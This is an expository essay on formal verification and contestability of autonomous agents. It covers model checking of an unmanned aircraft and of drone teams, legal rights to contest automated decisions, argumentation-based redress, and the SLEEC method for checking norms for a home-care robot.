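The group's largest aircraft study is *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), by Webster, Cameron and colleagues. Eight of its 23 properties come from the Rules of the Air, including one that the aircraft must not taxi without clearance. The researchers drew the other 15 from interviews with experts. These concern airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot. For example, the agent must know its fuel level before it starts to cruise, and must change its route if a notice closes the airspace ahead.

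Three of the collision rules have the same formula, so the 23 properties are not all distinct. Most of the properties also rest on the assumption that the sensors, the route planner and the flight controls work. The aircraft was a virtual prototype in a flight simulator.

AJPF's most useful result was a counterexample to the requirement that the agent eventually delete each fuel reading. An agent that kept an old reading could hold two fuel levels at once and approve a route it did not have the fuel for. In the counterexample, the aircraft had finished its mission and parked at Sumburgh airport with a reading of 200 litres still among its beliefs. The agent received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. The property held after the researchers added the missing deletion. Simulated flights had not exposed the fault because the aircraft always had enough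 fuel.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) reports that model checking found gaps in a satellite agent's plans that simulation and testing had missed. The agent had no plans for some awkward sequences of events, such as a repaired thruster reporting that it was broken again. Fisher and colleagues also describe a bug that could make a satellite try to move to two places at once if it received a new instruction while returning to its path.

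For rules about distances, the researchers needed a more detailed model that included positions, speeds and headings. One such rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. In the scenario, a single intruder flew straight at the aircraft without changing course. AJPF varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the aircraft kept at least 500 feet away in all of the roughly 1,000 cases.

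They then compared the model with the flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. This 309-foot difference was almost as large as the 320 feet by which the simulated aircraft cleared the 500-foot limit. The gap arose partly because the modelled aircraft turned instantly. When the researchers added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, still within the 500-foot rule. The discrepancy is a good reason to check such models against simulation before relying on a proof.

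A more detailed model can also cover fewer situations. If the sensor's report is just yes or no, AJPF checks both answers. If the model instead calculates the report from the positions of two aircraft, and those aircraft never meet head-on, AJPF never checks how the agent responds when they do. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

### Safety and human control in teams of people and drones

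*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) extends model checking to teams. In its disaster-response scenario, two teams use three drones to look for casualties. Bronze commanders watch the video and can fly a drone by hand, silver commanders assign tasks, and planning programs work out routes. The researchers modelled the people as agents too, for a total of 11 agents including the environment. They checked 31 formulas with MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems.

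Some formulas concern safety. If a drone detects an intruder or flies above its safe altitude, it must be in emergency-avoidance mode in the next state. If the weather is too risky, the drones must stay on the ground. If a drone enters a no-fly zone, the silver commander must be notified in the next state, although this formula does not keep the drone out.

Other properties concern human control. A bronze commander can take manual control only if the drone is neither avoiding an emergency nor low on battery. The emergency condition does not appear in the formula, so a reviewer has to read the definitions behind it. A planning program must not give a drone a new route while its commander is flying it. A failing drone that could crash into either the team's own hangar or a public car park needs the silver commander's permission to choose the hangar. When the commander in the model refused,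 the drone had to crash into the car park, and the researchers used a counterexample from MCMAS to explain why it could not choose the hangar. The property ensures that a person makes the decision, whether or not the decision is a good one.

The rule on manual control is debatable. It prevents a commander from interrupting an avoidance manoeuvre, but it also excludes the commander when intervention might matter most. Webster and colleagues instead assumed that a remote pilot could take control of their aircraft at any point. A model checker can verify either design, so choosing between them is a matter of validation.

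The studies differ enormously in scale and speed:

| Study | Checker | Properties | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues, 2011 | SPIN, on a simple model | Three Rules of the Air | Not stated | Milliseconds |
| Webster and colleagues, 2011 | AJPF, on the 44-plan agent | The same three rules | Not stated | Minutes to hours |
| Webster and colleagues, 2014 | AJPF, on the faulty agent | Deletion of fuel readings | 28, then stopped at the error | 5 min 41 s |
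| Webster and colleagues, 2014 | AJPF, on the repaired agent | Deletion of fuel readings | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, 2023 | MCMAS | 31 formulas on safety, control and ethics | About 7.0 × 10³⁸ | 9.5 s |

AJPF took about 20 seconds per state on a 2012 computer because it had to execute around 1.7 billion Java instructions to cover 365 states. MCMAS is faster because it handles huge sets of states at once, but it works on a hand-written model, so engineers would still have to show that the drones' software behaves like the model.

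The team study is also limited because its designers had to know every situation and its consequences in advance. In the model, agents also see each other's actions immediately, whereas a real radio link can be slow or fail.

### When the agent's belief is false

A correct decision based on a false belief can still kill someone. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that if the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty:

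G (B can-leave → (B found ∨ B empty))

Here ∨ means "or". If the sensors cannot detect a survivor under rubble, the robot may leave the survivor there, and the proof will still be correct.

The researchers accept this but reply that nobody can model the real world exactly, so a proof about outcomes would always depend on an imperfect model. They also compare the agent to a person. We generally regard people as acting safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option, even if things turn out badly. Certifiers of ordinary aircraft assume that the pilot will try to be safe, whereas engineers can check whether an agent does. An investigator could also tell whether a machine knowingly chose a dangerous option or was misinformed.

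Under this proposal, engineers must analyse the accuracy of the machine's beliefs separately, and can then combine the two results. If the search robot's sensors detect every survivor and its motors work properly, the robot will either find the person or leave an area that really is empty. Separating the analyses is useful because it shows engineers exactly what the sensor tests have to establish. But the combined guarantee is only as reliable as the sensors, and the head-on example shows how quickly a 5% error rate can weaken it.

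The comparison with people also seems too generous to the agent. A competent pilot doubts an instrument reading that doesn't match the view from the window, but an agent could accept every reading and still satisfy these formulas. Designers can explicitly require some of this competence, as with the 2014 aircraft, which had to keep requesting new information from its subsystems. Verification can also catch false beliefs that come from the agent's own program, as it did with the old fuel reading.

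Uncertainty causes a further problem. Fisher and colleagues express their general requirement as:

B(φ → F bad) → G ¬I φ

In the formula, I means "the agent intends", so an agent that believes φ will eventually lead to something bad must never intend φ. In an emergency landing, every option might be bad, so an agent that followed this rule strictly might have nothing left to choose. The researchers therefore want to verify instead that the agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the others. That would require probabilities for each option and a ranking of harms for cases where one landing site endangers people and another only property.

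## When can a machine's decision be contested?

An agent that picks the least bad option needs a ranking of harms, and the people it disadvantages most may want to challenge that ranking. Lawmakers had cases such as loan refusals in mind when they wrote the existing rights to challenge automated decisions. These rights cover some decisions by care robots but probably very few by self-driving cars. A challenge also needs an explanation of the decision, evidence and some way to change the machine, and changing the machine can invalidate the proof that it is safe.

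### Legal rights and policy principles

Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand human intervention in an automated decision, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

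Some of a care robot's decisions could meet these conditions. A robot that decides by itself whether to report a refused dose of medicine uses health data about a known person, and the consequences may be serious. But if a nurse actually makes the decision, it is not solely automated, and the resident has no right to contest it under Article 22.

A car's emergency manoeuvre fits the article poorly. The car's cameras may record an identifiable pedestrian, and a collision would affect that person, but the car brakes for anyone in its way, so a court might not treat the braking as a decision that data protection law covers. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) cites two EU judgments, both about credit checks. In one, the SCHUFA case of 2023, the court read the word "decision" broadly, which might slightly strengthen a pedestrian's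 claim.

The wording of Article 22 is not settled either. The European Commission proposed weakening it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights group EDRi, but a draft compromise between member states dropped the proposal. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the governments had agreed their position on the wider package and would enter negotiations.

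The United Kingdom has replaced its own version of Article 22. The main changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, organisations can now make automated decisions on any lawful basis if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and offer genuine human intervention. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they will often apply to care robots.

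Policy principles cover more machines but have less force. Principle 1.3 of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks those who build and run AI systems to give adversely affected people the information they need to challenge an output. The OECD's definition of AI includes systems that act on physical surroundings, so the principle covers autonomous cars and drones. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older wording, in which the challenge was to be based on plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision. The current text, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, asks developers for that explanation only "where feasible and useful", but makes no such exception for the information people need to challenge an output. It is hard to see how a maker could enable a challenge well without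 explaining the decision.

The UK principle of contestability and redress, set out in a 2023 white paper, also applies across sectors. Regulators are expected to clarify existing routes to redress, but the principle creates no new right. Someone injured by a car will therefore usually have to rely on an ordinary claim for compensation.

Compensation may also be the most that person can get from a challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing enough information for someone to demand that a decision be revoked. Nobody can revoke a collision the way a bank can revoke a loan refusal, but people can still contest who was at fault and whether the machine should behave the same way next time.

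### What a challenge needs

Leofante and colleagues set out five things that have to be in place before anyone can contest a decision in practice:

- a model, M, which turns an input x into an output y = M(x)
- an explanation method, which shows how the model behaves or reasons
- a redress method, which corrects the system if a challenge succeeds
- the challenger's grounds, meaning their reasons or evidence
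- a channel through which the challenger and the system can interact.

Explainable systems often lack the redress method, so people can find out about a fault without being able to get it corrected.

A challenger may object to the output, the reasoning in one case, or the whole model. Leofante and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that refuses a loan to an employed applicant who has had career breaks. The table adds an imaginary drone that brings medicine to a care home but waits outside because its camera has reported people below.

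| Target | Objection to the bank | Objection to the drone | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The bank should have granted the loan | The drone should have delivered the medicine | None, though an explanation allows a stronger challenge |
| Reasoning in this case | The bank counted parental leave against the applicant | The drone relied on an old camera reading | Local: the steps from this input to this output |
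| Whole model | The bank's definition of continuous employment is unfair | The drone never discards old readings | Global: how the model treats all inputs |

Many explanation methods only relate inputs to outputs. They might show the applicant that career breaks lowered their chances, but not that the bank had a rule defining continuous employment. To contest the reasoning, the applicant needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects the steps the model took. Such an explanation is much easier to produce for a rational agent, because a log of its beliefs and selected plans directly records its reasoning.

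Even a faithful explanation may not reveal the error. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the drone, it might be "if nobody had been below, the drone would have delivered the medicine". This is true, but the family could not learn from it that the reading was ten minutes old. Huang and Grote likewise find such explanations inefficient for detecting errors in data.

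Freiesleben and colleagues prove that several common explanation methods show at most that a model makes an error somewhere near the disputed case, so the disputed decision itself could still be correct. They identify three kinds of evidence that, by the decision-maker's own standards, should overturn a decision. All three also apply to machines such as the drone.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is a wrong input. If the family can show that nobody was below and that the program would have delivered the medicine with the correct input, the decision was wrong. Another ground is relevant evidence that the system never considered. For example, the people below might have been care workers waiting under a roof to collect the medicine.

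The last kind applies to learned components. Suppose engineers train ten image classifiers in the same way, and all ten perform about equally well overall. Seven detect people in the disputed image and three do not. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this image. This is a good reason not to treat the answer from the drone's classifier as settled, though it does not show that the classifier made a mistake.

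Both papers recommend letting people query a model a limited number of times with their own inputs. That seems a good idea for the drone too, and it resembles the "what if" questions in the IEEE transparency standard.

However, Freiesleben and colleagues mostly consider cases in which both sides benefit from a correct decision, and they acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial. After a crash, the car's maker may face a large claim and have a strong reason to defend what the car did. Freiesleben and colleagues' three kinds of evidence also concern facts and predictions, but someone might accept every fact about an emergency landing and still object to the ranking of harms. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) covers such objections by including ethical grounds among its five grounds for a challenge. Another is that people cannot intervene or override the machine. Someone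 could use that ground to contest the disaster-response study's rule that stops a commander from taking control during an emergency manoeuvre.

### Calculating which arguments stand

Computational argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments, records which ones attack which, and calculates which can be accepted. Leofante and colleagues think it is ideally suited to contestable AI because the same structure can support explanation, redress and dialogue.

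For an illustration, take three arguments about the drone:

- *a*: Deliver the medicine.
- *b*: People are below the drone.
- *c*: That sensor reading is stale.

Argument *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. In the most cautious standard method, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it has fallen, and it falls if any standing argument attacks it. The calculation begins with arguments that nothing attacks:

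1. Nothing attacks *c*, so *c* stands.
2. Since *c* attacks *b*, *b* falls.
3. The only attacker of *a* has fallen, so *a* stands.

The result is {*a*, *c*}, so the drone delivers the medicine. Suppose someone adds *d*, "a second camera saw people one second ago", which attacks *c*. Then *d* is accepted, *c* is rejected, *b* is accepted and *a* is rejected, so the drone waits. Anyone can follow the calculation and see which argument they would have to defeat to change the result.

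The original three arguments leave a dangerous gap. A stale reading gives little reason to think that people are below, and none to think that the area is clear. A careful designer would add *e*, "no fresh reading shows that the area is clear", and have it attack *a* directly. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*, the family is right that the reading is stale, but the drone should still wait. The method calculated correctly both times, so people have to notice when an argument is missing.

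Sometimes the method gives no answer. If one camera reports people and another reports a clear area, the two reports attack each other, and the method neither accepts nor rejects either one. Whether to deliver is then undecided too, so the designers have to specify what the drone does then. Waiting is the obvious choice if the drone has plenty of battery.

### Arguments with strengths

The strength of evidence is usually a matter of degree. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which every argument has a base score from 0 to 1. Arguments can support or attack one another, and each of these links has a weight from 0 to 1. The contestability problem is to find new weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength.

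One of the formulas they use is simple when an argument has a single attacker and no supporters:

strength = base score × (1 − link weight × attacker's strength)

In another invented version of the drone example, the base scores are 0.8 for delivering, 0.9 for people being below and 0.8 for the reading being stale. The link from "people are below" to "deliver" has weight 1, and the link from "stale" to "people are below" has weight 0.5. The strengths are:

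- "stale": 0.8
- "people are below": 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54
- "deliver": 0.8 × (1 − 1 × 0.54) ≈ 0.37

Suppose the drone delivers only if the strength of "deliver" is at least 0.5. The family argues that staleness should count for more. Raising the weight of that link from 0.5 to about 0.73 reduces "people are below" to 0.375 and raises "deliver" to exactly 0.5.

Yin and colleagues find such changes automatically. Their algorithm measures how sensitive the final strength is to each weight, adjusts all the weights a little in the helpful direction, and repeats. The sensitivity is about +0.58 for the staleness link and −0.43 for the link from "people are below" to "deliver", so the algorithm would give more weight to staleness and less to people being below. The family asked only for the first change, and the second would make the drone more willing to descend over people in every other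 case. Engineers would have to make that weight constant before running the algorithm.

The researchers tested the algorithm on randomly generated networks of 10 to 100 arguments, and on denser ones with up to 904 links. It reached the desired strength every time, occasionally after more than one attempt, and the average time never exceeded 12.5 seconds. They chose targets they had proved attainable, and did not test the method on real disputes or real users. They also do not show how to satisfy several desired outcomes at once, which an operator with more than one complaint would need to do.

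### Challenges before and after the event

A resident can challenge a care robot's decision while the robot waits, but a car's emergency stop leaves no time for that. Aijaz accepts that an immediate challenge is not always possible in high-stakes settings. For emergency manoeuvres, people have to challenge the design beforehand or the decision afterwards.

Before the machine enters service, people can contest the whole model, including the rules it follows, and debate what those rules should be. Formal verification can help. If a resident worries that the drone might descend onto someone, engineers can express the worry as a property and have a model checker look for a counterexample, so the resident doesn't need to understand the program.

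People who contest a machine's decision after the fact depend on records. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an ethical black box, like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state so investigators could work out how and why an accident happened. The data recorders that cars must carry under the new UN rules serve a similar purpose.

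For the waiting drone, the box would need to record at least:

- each camera reading and the time the camera took it
- the agent's beliefs, and the plan it selected
- the other options it had, and why it rejected them
- the exact version of the program, including any weights.

The family would need the recorded times to show that the reading was stale. They would also find it hard to challenge the machine's choice without a record of the options it rejected. Engineers would need the program's version if they wanted to replay the decision with a corrected input. Replay is reliable only if the program is repeatable or the box also records its random choices.

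In a care home, the box would record people who are ill, undressed or confused, and it might keep recording for years before anyone needed the data. The maker or operator will usually hold the records, and may also be the party they could harm most. A sensible arrangement would give an independent investigator access to the records and show the challenger only the relevant part. Investigators should also compare the box's records with other evidence, because even an intact record can be wrong if a camera failed.

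Challenging a decision after it has been made can be very slow. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists disputes over algorithms used by governments and companies. One over home care in Arkansas lasted seven years, and one in Idaho is still going after more than 14. Some were much quicker. Stanford, for example, abandoned its vaccine distribution algorithm within a year. None of these three cases involved a robot, but a fleet of robots could repeat the same mistake many times during a seven-year dispute.

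The injured person may also have died or be unable to bring a challenge. Leofante and colleagues mention proposals for representatives and group actions, and both seem particularly useful for physical machines. A group could notice a pattern that no single person would see.

### Why redress can require a new proof

If a challenge succeeds, engineers may have to change the machine. Suppose they had already proved that a model of the machine, M, satisfies a safety property φ, written M ⊨ φ. The change produces a new model, M′. The old proof does not establish that M′ ⊨ φ, even if the change is small and everyone agrees that it is fair.

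Some forms of redress do not change the program, so the proof still holds for the same model. The operator can apologise, pay compensation, send the medicine again or correct a false entry in the drone's data. But if the fault was in the program, the same failure will happen again.

Suppose the drone originally descends only when it has a fresh reading that the area is clear. After its camera fails, it waits indefinitely, and the family complains. The engineers' quickest repair is to make the drone ignore any reading more than five seconds old and descend if no other reading stands in the way. This deals with the complaint, but a model checker would return a counterexample like this:

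1. The camera detects people below, and the drone waits.
2. The camera fails.
3. Five seconds later, the drone discards the reading.
4. The drone descends, although the people are still there.

A better repair is to have the drone take a new reading when the old one becomes stale, and call a staff member if it cannot get one within 30 seconds. The engineers should check the original safety property again, along with a new one based on the complaint.

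| Version | Descends only with a fresh, clear reading | A stale reading never causes an endless wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No |
| Ignore stale readings | No | Yes |
| Take a new reading, then call staff | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the new property in the specification prevents a later change from undoing the redress unnoticed. But as complaints accumulate, the properties may conflict. Suppose one complaint leads to a rule that the drone must always deliver within ten minutes, and another to a rule that it must never descend while people are below. If people stay there for more than ten minutes, no program can satisfy both rules. A model checker can detect the conflict, but people have to decide which rule takes priority.

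Repeating the proof can take time. AJPF took almost two hours to check one property of the repaired aircraft agent. That is acceptable after a serious complaint, but too long if the machine is supposed to adjust itself during a conversation. Learned components may be even harder to recheck. Leofante and colleagues expect that redress will sometimes involve retraining, which can change a component's behaviour in cases unrelated to the complaint.

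Engineers could reduce the work by verifying a range of permitted changes in advance. In the example with strengths, suppose they fix the weight of the link from "people are below" to "deliver" at 1 and allow staleness weights from 0 to 0.7. The strength of "deliver" rises with the staleness weight, so they need to check only the upper end of the range, where the strength is about 0.48. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the drone will wait in this situation whatever weight the operator chooses within the range. But the family wanted a weight of 0.73, so granting their request would still require a new proof, and probably a good argument about why the engineers set the limit at 0.7.

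The operator also has to decide what the machine does while the engineers work on the repair. It is usually better to restrict a safety-critical machine to tasks that the fault does not affect, or to withdraw it, than to keep using it with a known fault or install the repair before it has been verified. This can also harm people. If a drone that delivers medicine to a care home is grounded, the home needs someone who can carry the medicine instead.

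For the same reason, a safety-critical machine should not rewrite its safety rules whenever a challenge seems persuasive. Anyone who could get the drone to treat a reading as stale could make it descend. The machine can accept an objection immediately, record it and, where there is time, pause or call a person. Engineers should verify any change to the rules before it takes effect.

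## How are ethical norms turned into rules that can be checked?

Engineers can turn a complaint about a delivery drone into a property fairly easily, because the complaint concerns particular events at particular times. A norm such as "respect people's autonomy" mentions no events or times. The SLEEC method is one way to get from such norms to rules that a model checker can handle. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages:

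1. List the machine's capabilities, meaning what it can detect and do.
2. Decide which principles apply, and rewrite them as normative requirements, which are precise rules for this one machine.
3. Check the set of rules for faults such as conflicts.
4. Build the rules into the machine's design and training, and into software that blocks forbidden actions in operation.
5. Verify that the design obeys the rules.

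The team can return to an earlier stage whenever it finds a problem. If it cannot complete a stage at all, the project ends.

Their running example is ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks for the robot: helping someone cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire.

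### From principles to rules

ALMI's capabilities are either events or measures. An event happens at a particular moment, such as MealTime, which comes from a timer, or CallEmergencySupport, which the robot performs. A measure is a value that the robot can read whenever it needs to, such as userOccupied. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter.

The list of capabilities and the list of norms affect each other. A camera that can detect a fall raises questions of privacy. A robot that can tell when someone is unwell has a duty of care, so it needs a way to fetch help. After considering what published ethical frameworks require, ALMI's developers added the measure humanAssents, which is true if the person agrees to a call for support.

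No sensor can detect autonomy, so the team picks a proxy, something concrete that stands for the principle. The proxy is assent, which the robot checks for by voice recognition. This step can go wrong in many ways. For example, someone with a cognitive impairment might say yes without understanding the question, and humanAssents would still be true.

Experts may also disagree about which principle a rule serves. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, asked four researchers to review their rules for a rehabilitation robot. One clause stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two reviewers thought the clause protected autonomy. Another thought it only reflected a legal requirement, and the team agreed with that reviewer.

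A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response and usually a time limit. It can also have defeaters, which are "unless" clauses that cancel the response or replace it with another. ALMI's rule about meals, for example, is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The three sample rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied: RemindLater instead |
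| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (no defeater) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents: no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

### A conflict and its repair

Each of these rules looks sensible alone, but R2 and R3 conflict. Suppose someone falls and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. Counting in minutes from the fall:

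- R3 bars any call from 0 to 4.
- R2 requires a call at some point from 1 to 3.

Every moment at which a call would satisfy R2 is inside the period when R3 forbids one, so no robot can obey both rules. More generally, if the alarm goes off *a* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. R3 blocks that whole period if *a* + 2 ≤ 4, which means that the alarm comes within two minutes of the fall. If it comes after two and a half minutes, the robot can still call in the half minute between the end of the bar and R2's deadline. (Calinescu and colleagues mention a three-minute bar when they discuss this conflict, but the rule they print has four.)

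They fix this by shortening the bar to one minute. If the alarm comes at or after the fall, R2's deadline is at least two minutes after the fall and the bar ends one minute after it, so the robot always has at least a minute to call.

The repaired rules protect the person's autonomy less, because once the minute is over, none of them forbids the robot to call support against the person's wishes. The people who wrote the rules have to decide whether the repair justifies this weaker protection.

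### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a worse problem. This defeater was meant to respect refusals, but it also applies when a person is unconscious and cannot assent. humanAssents is then false, so R3 bars the robot from calling for help. The bar ends after four minutes, but nothing requires the robot to call then either, so the person can be left without help.

Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, userResponsive, and apply the bar only if the person responds and does not assent. With the shorter bar, this gives a revised rule, R3′:

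| After a fall | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| The person assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| The person responds but does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| The person does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The robot now needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception component to check for a response. The team therefore returns to stage 1.

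R3′ still has a gap because, under the language's formal semantics, the robot reads the measures in a rule's conditions when the rule is triggered. If someone falls, refuses help and loses consciousness three minutes later, R3′ does not require a call. The designers could have the robot report the fall again every minute so that it rereads both measures. But each new report about a conscious person who refuses help would start another one-minute bar, and several in a row could bring back the original conflict by blocking a call about smoke for the full two minutes.

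### Four kinds of fault

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines such faults in terms of the runs that a set of rules permits. For a set of rules R, L(R) is the set of all runs that obey every rule in R.

| Fault | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation that the rules allow to arise, no continuation obeys them all | No run in L(R) continues from that situation |
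| Redundancy | Removing rule r permits no new runs | L(R without r) = L(R) |
| Over-restrictiveness | No permitted run achieves a purpose p | L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅ |
| Insufficiency | Some permitted run includes an unwanted behaviour c | L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅ |

R3 is over-restrictive because no permitted run achieves the purpose of getting prompt help for an unresponsive person. R3′ is insufficient if the team is concerned about a person who refuses help and then passes out.

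One of the rules for the dressing robot in the same study is redundant. It requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. Two other rules require the robot to send a signal on such a request and then open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. A robot that follows these two rules also satisfies the 30-minute rule. The 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant if the 20-minute limit were raised to 40 minutes.

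The curtain rule also shows how easily people can misjudge the effect of a defeater they write. The defeater removes the duty to open the curtains when the user is underdressed, but it does not forbid opening them, so a robot that exposed an undressed person to the street would still be obeying the rule. Protecting privacy would require an explicit prohibition.

### Checking rules in pairs

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that interact through events. An event called tock marks the passing of one unit of time. The model checker FDR then runs the processes for two rules side by side. An event that appears in both rules can happen only if both allow it. The rules conflict if the pair can reach a state after which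 nothing can happen, or nothing except the passing of time.

With one tock per minute, a run that exposes the conflict between R2 and the original R3 is:

HumanOnFloor, humanAssents.false, tock, SmokeDetectorAlarm, tock, tock

At this point R2 lets no more time pass without a call, and R3 does not allow the call. The pair is stuck.

FDR also detects conflicts that a machine could avoid by acting sooner. Getir Yaman and colleagues studied a firefighting drone that must go home within one minute if its battery is critical and the air is cool. Another rule forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. In FDR's counterexample, the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds after its battery becomes critical, and another 47 seconds pass. The drone could have gone home before the alarm, but the rules allowed it to wait, and by the end of the minute it cannot obey both rules.

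By the same reasoning, the one-minute bar does not fully reconcile ALMI's rules. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and the robot has still not called support 90 seconds later, when a person falls, responds and refuses help. The new bar lasts until 150 seconds after the alarm, but R2's deadline is at 120 seconds. The designers could prevent this conflict by requiring the robot to call support as soon as it detects smoke, or by letting smoke override R3′. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their description of the implementation, but not in the printed rules, so a checker working from those rules could not take it into account.

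For the drone, FDR found 8 conflicts and 22 redundancies among 17 rules. For a robot that helps people dress, it found 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies among 21 rules. The experts who had written the rules agreed that all of these were genuine, but not all were clashes of values. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts had used different names for the same capability, and many of the drone's redundancies arose because several experts had written similar rules.

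Checking pairs keeps each search small, and the experts found the results easier to follow than a list of problems across the whole set would have been. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 possible pairs, but only 49 share a capability and need checking. With the experts' original time limits, all the checks took less than 40 minutes. Longer limits make checking much harder because the measures can change at every tock. When the researchers multiplied the limits by eight, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs did not finish within six hours.

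### Checking the whole set

LEGOS, the tool that Feng and colleagues use, translates all the rules into logic and asks whether any run can satisfy them together. For R2 and the original R3, with times in minutes, the translation amounts to:

- For every smoke alarm at time *a*, there is a call at some time *c* with *a* ≤ *c* ≤ *a* + 2.
- For every fall at time *f* without assent, there is no call at any time *c* with *f* ≤ *c* ≤ *f* + 4.

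With *f* = 0 and *a* = 1, the call has to come between 1 and 3 but not between 0 and 4. No number meets both conditions. LEGOS produces a proof that the demands cannot all be met, traces it back to the original rules and highlights the clauses responsible. A lawyer or an ethicist can see which words cause the problem without reading any logic.

To test for over-restrictiveness, the team checks the rules together with a purpose, such as placing a call within four minutes of a fall if the person does not respond. If no run satisfies both, the rules are too strict. To test for insufficiency, the team checks the rules together with an unwanted behaviour. If a run satisfies the rules and still includes that behaviour, LEGOS shows it as an example of what the rules fail to prevent.

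The search for conflicts in particular situations reports only real conflicts, but it misses a class of conflicts that arises through chains of obligations, so an empty report does not prove that there are none. LEGOS can find an insufficiency only if someone has thought of the unwanted behaviour and written it down.

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS on nine case studies with 233 rules in total. The systems included ALMI, a drone that treats tree diseases, a hospital triage assistant and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. LEGOS then took between 20 and 46 seconds per case study, and found:

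| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in a particular situation | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The genuine faults add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. ALMI had the most rules, 39, but only three conflicts and one genuine insufficiency. A system that monitors drivers' attention had 28 rules, eight conflicts and both of the over-restrictive cases. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only under particular conditions, which helps explain why the manual reviews had missed them.

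More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, meaning the teams had left something out. Most of their repairs were new rules. The team for the car started with 19 rules and added 20.

The study shows that the tool finds faults that careful people overlook, but it is weaker evidence that the tool is better than other methods. The study had no control group, and the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and Townsend also co-wrote all three main papers on the SLEEC language and its checkers, so these papers are not independent tests of the method.

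### Verifying the robot's design

Stage 5 checks whether the design of the robot's control software follows the rules. Engineers describe the software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then searches for a run of the design that breaks a rule. The robot may do other things, as long as the events in the rule happen in the right order and on time.

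Calinescu and colleagues describe an example in which engineers mistakenly design ALMI to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. They check this design against R3 and find a counterexample. It is mealtime and the user is not busy, so the robot tells the user about the meal. One minute later it starts to fetch ingredients, and then the user falls.

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
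|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the fall but keeps fetching ingredients |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 4 | R3's deadline passes |
| 5 | The robot establishes that the user assents, and calls support |

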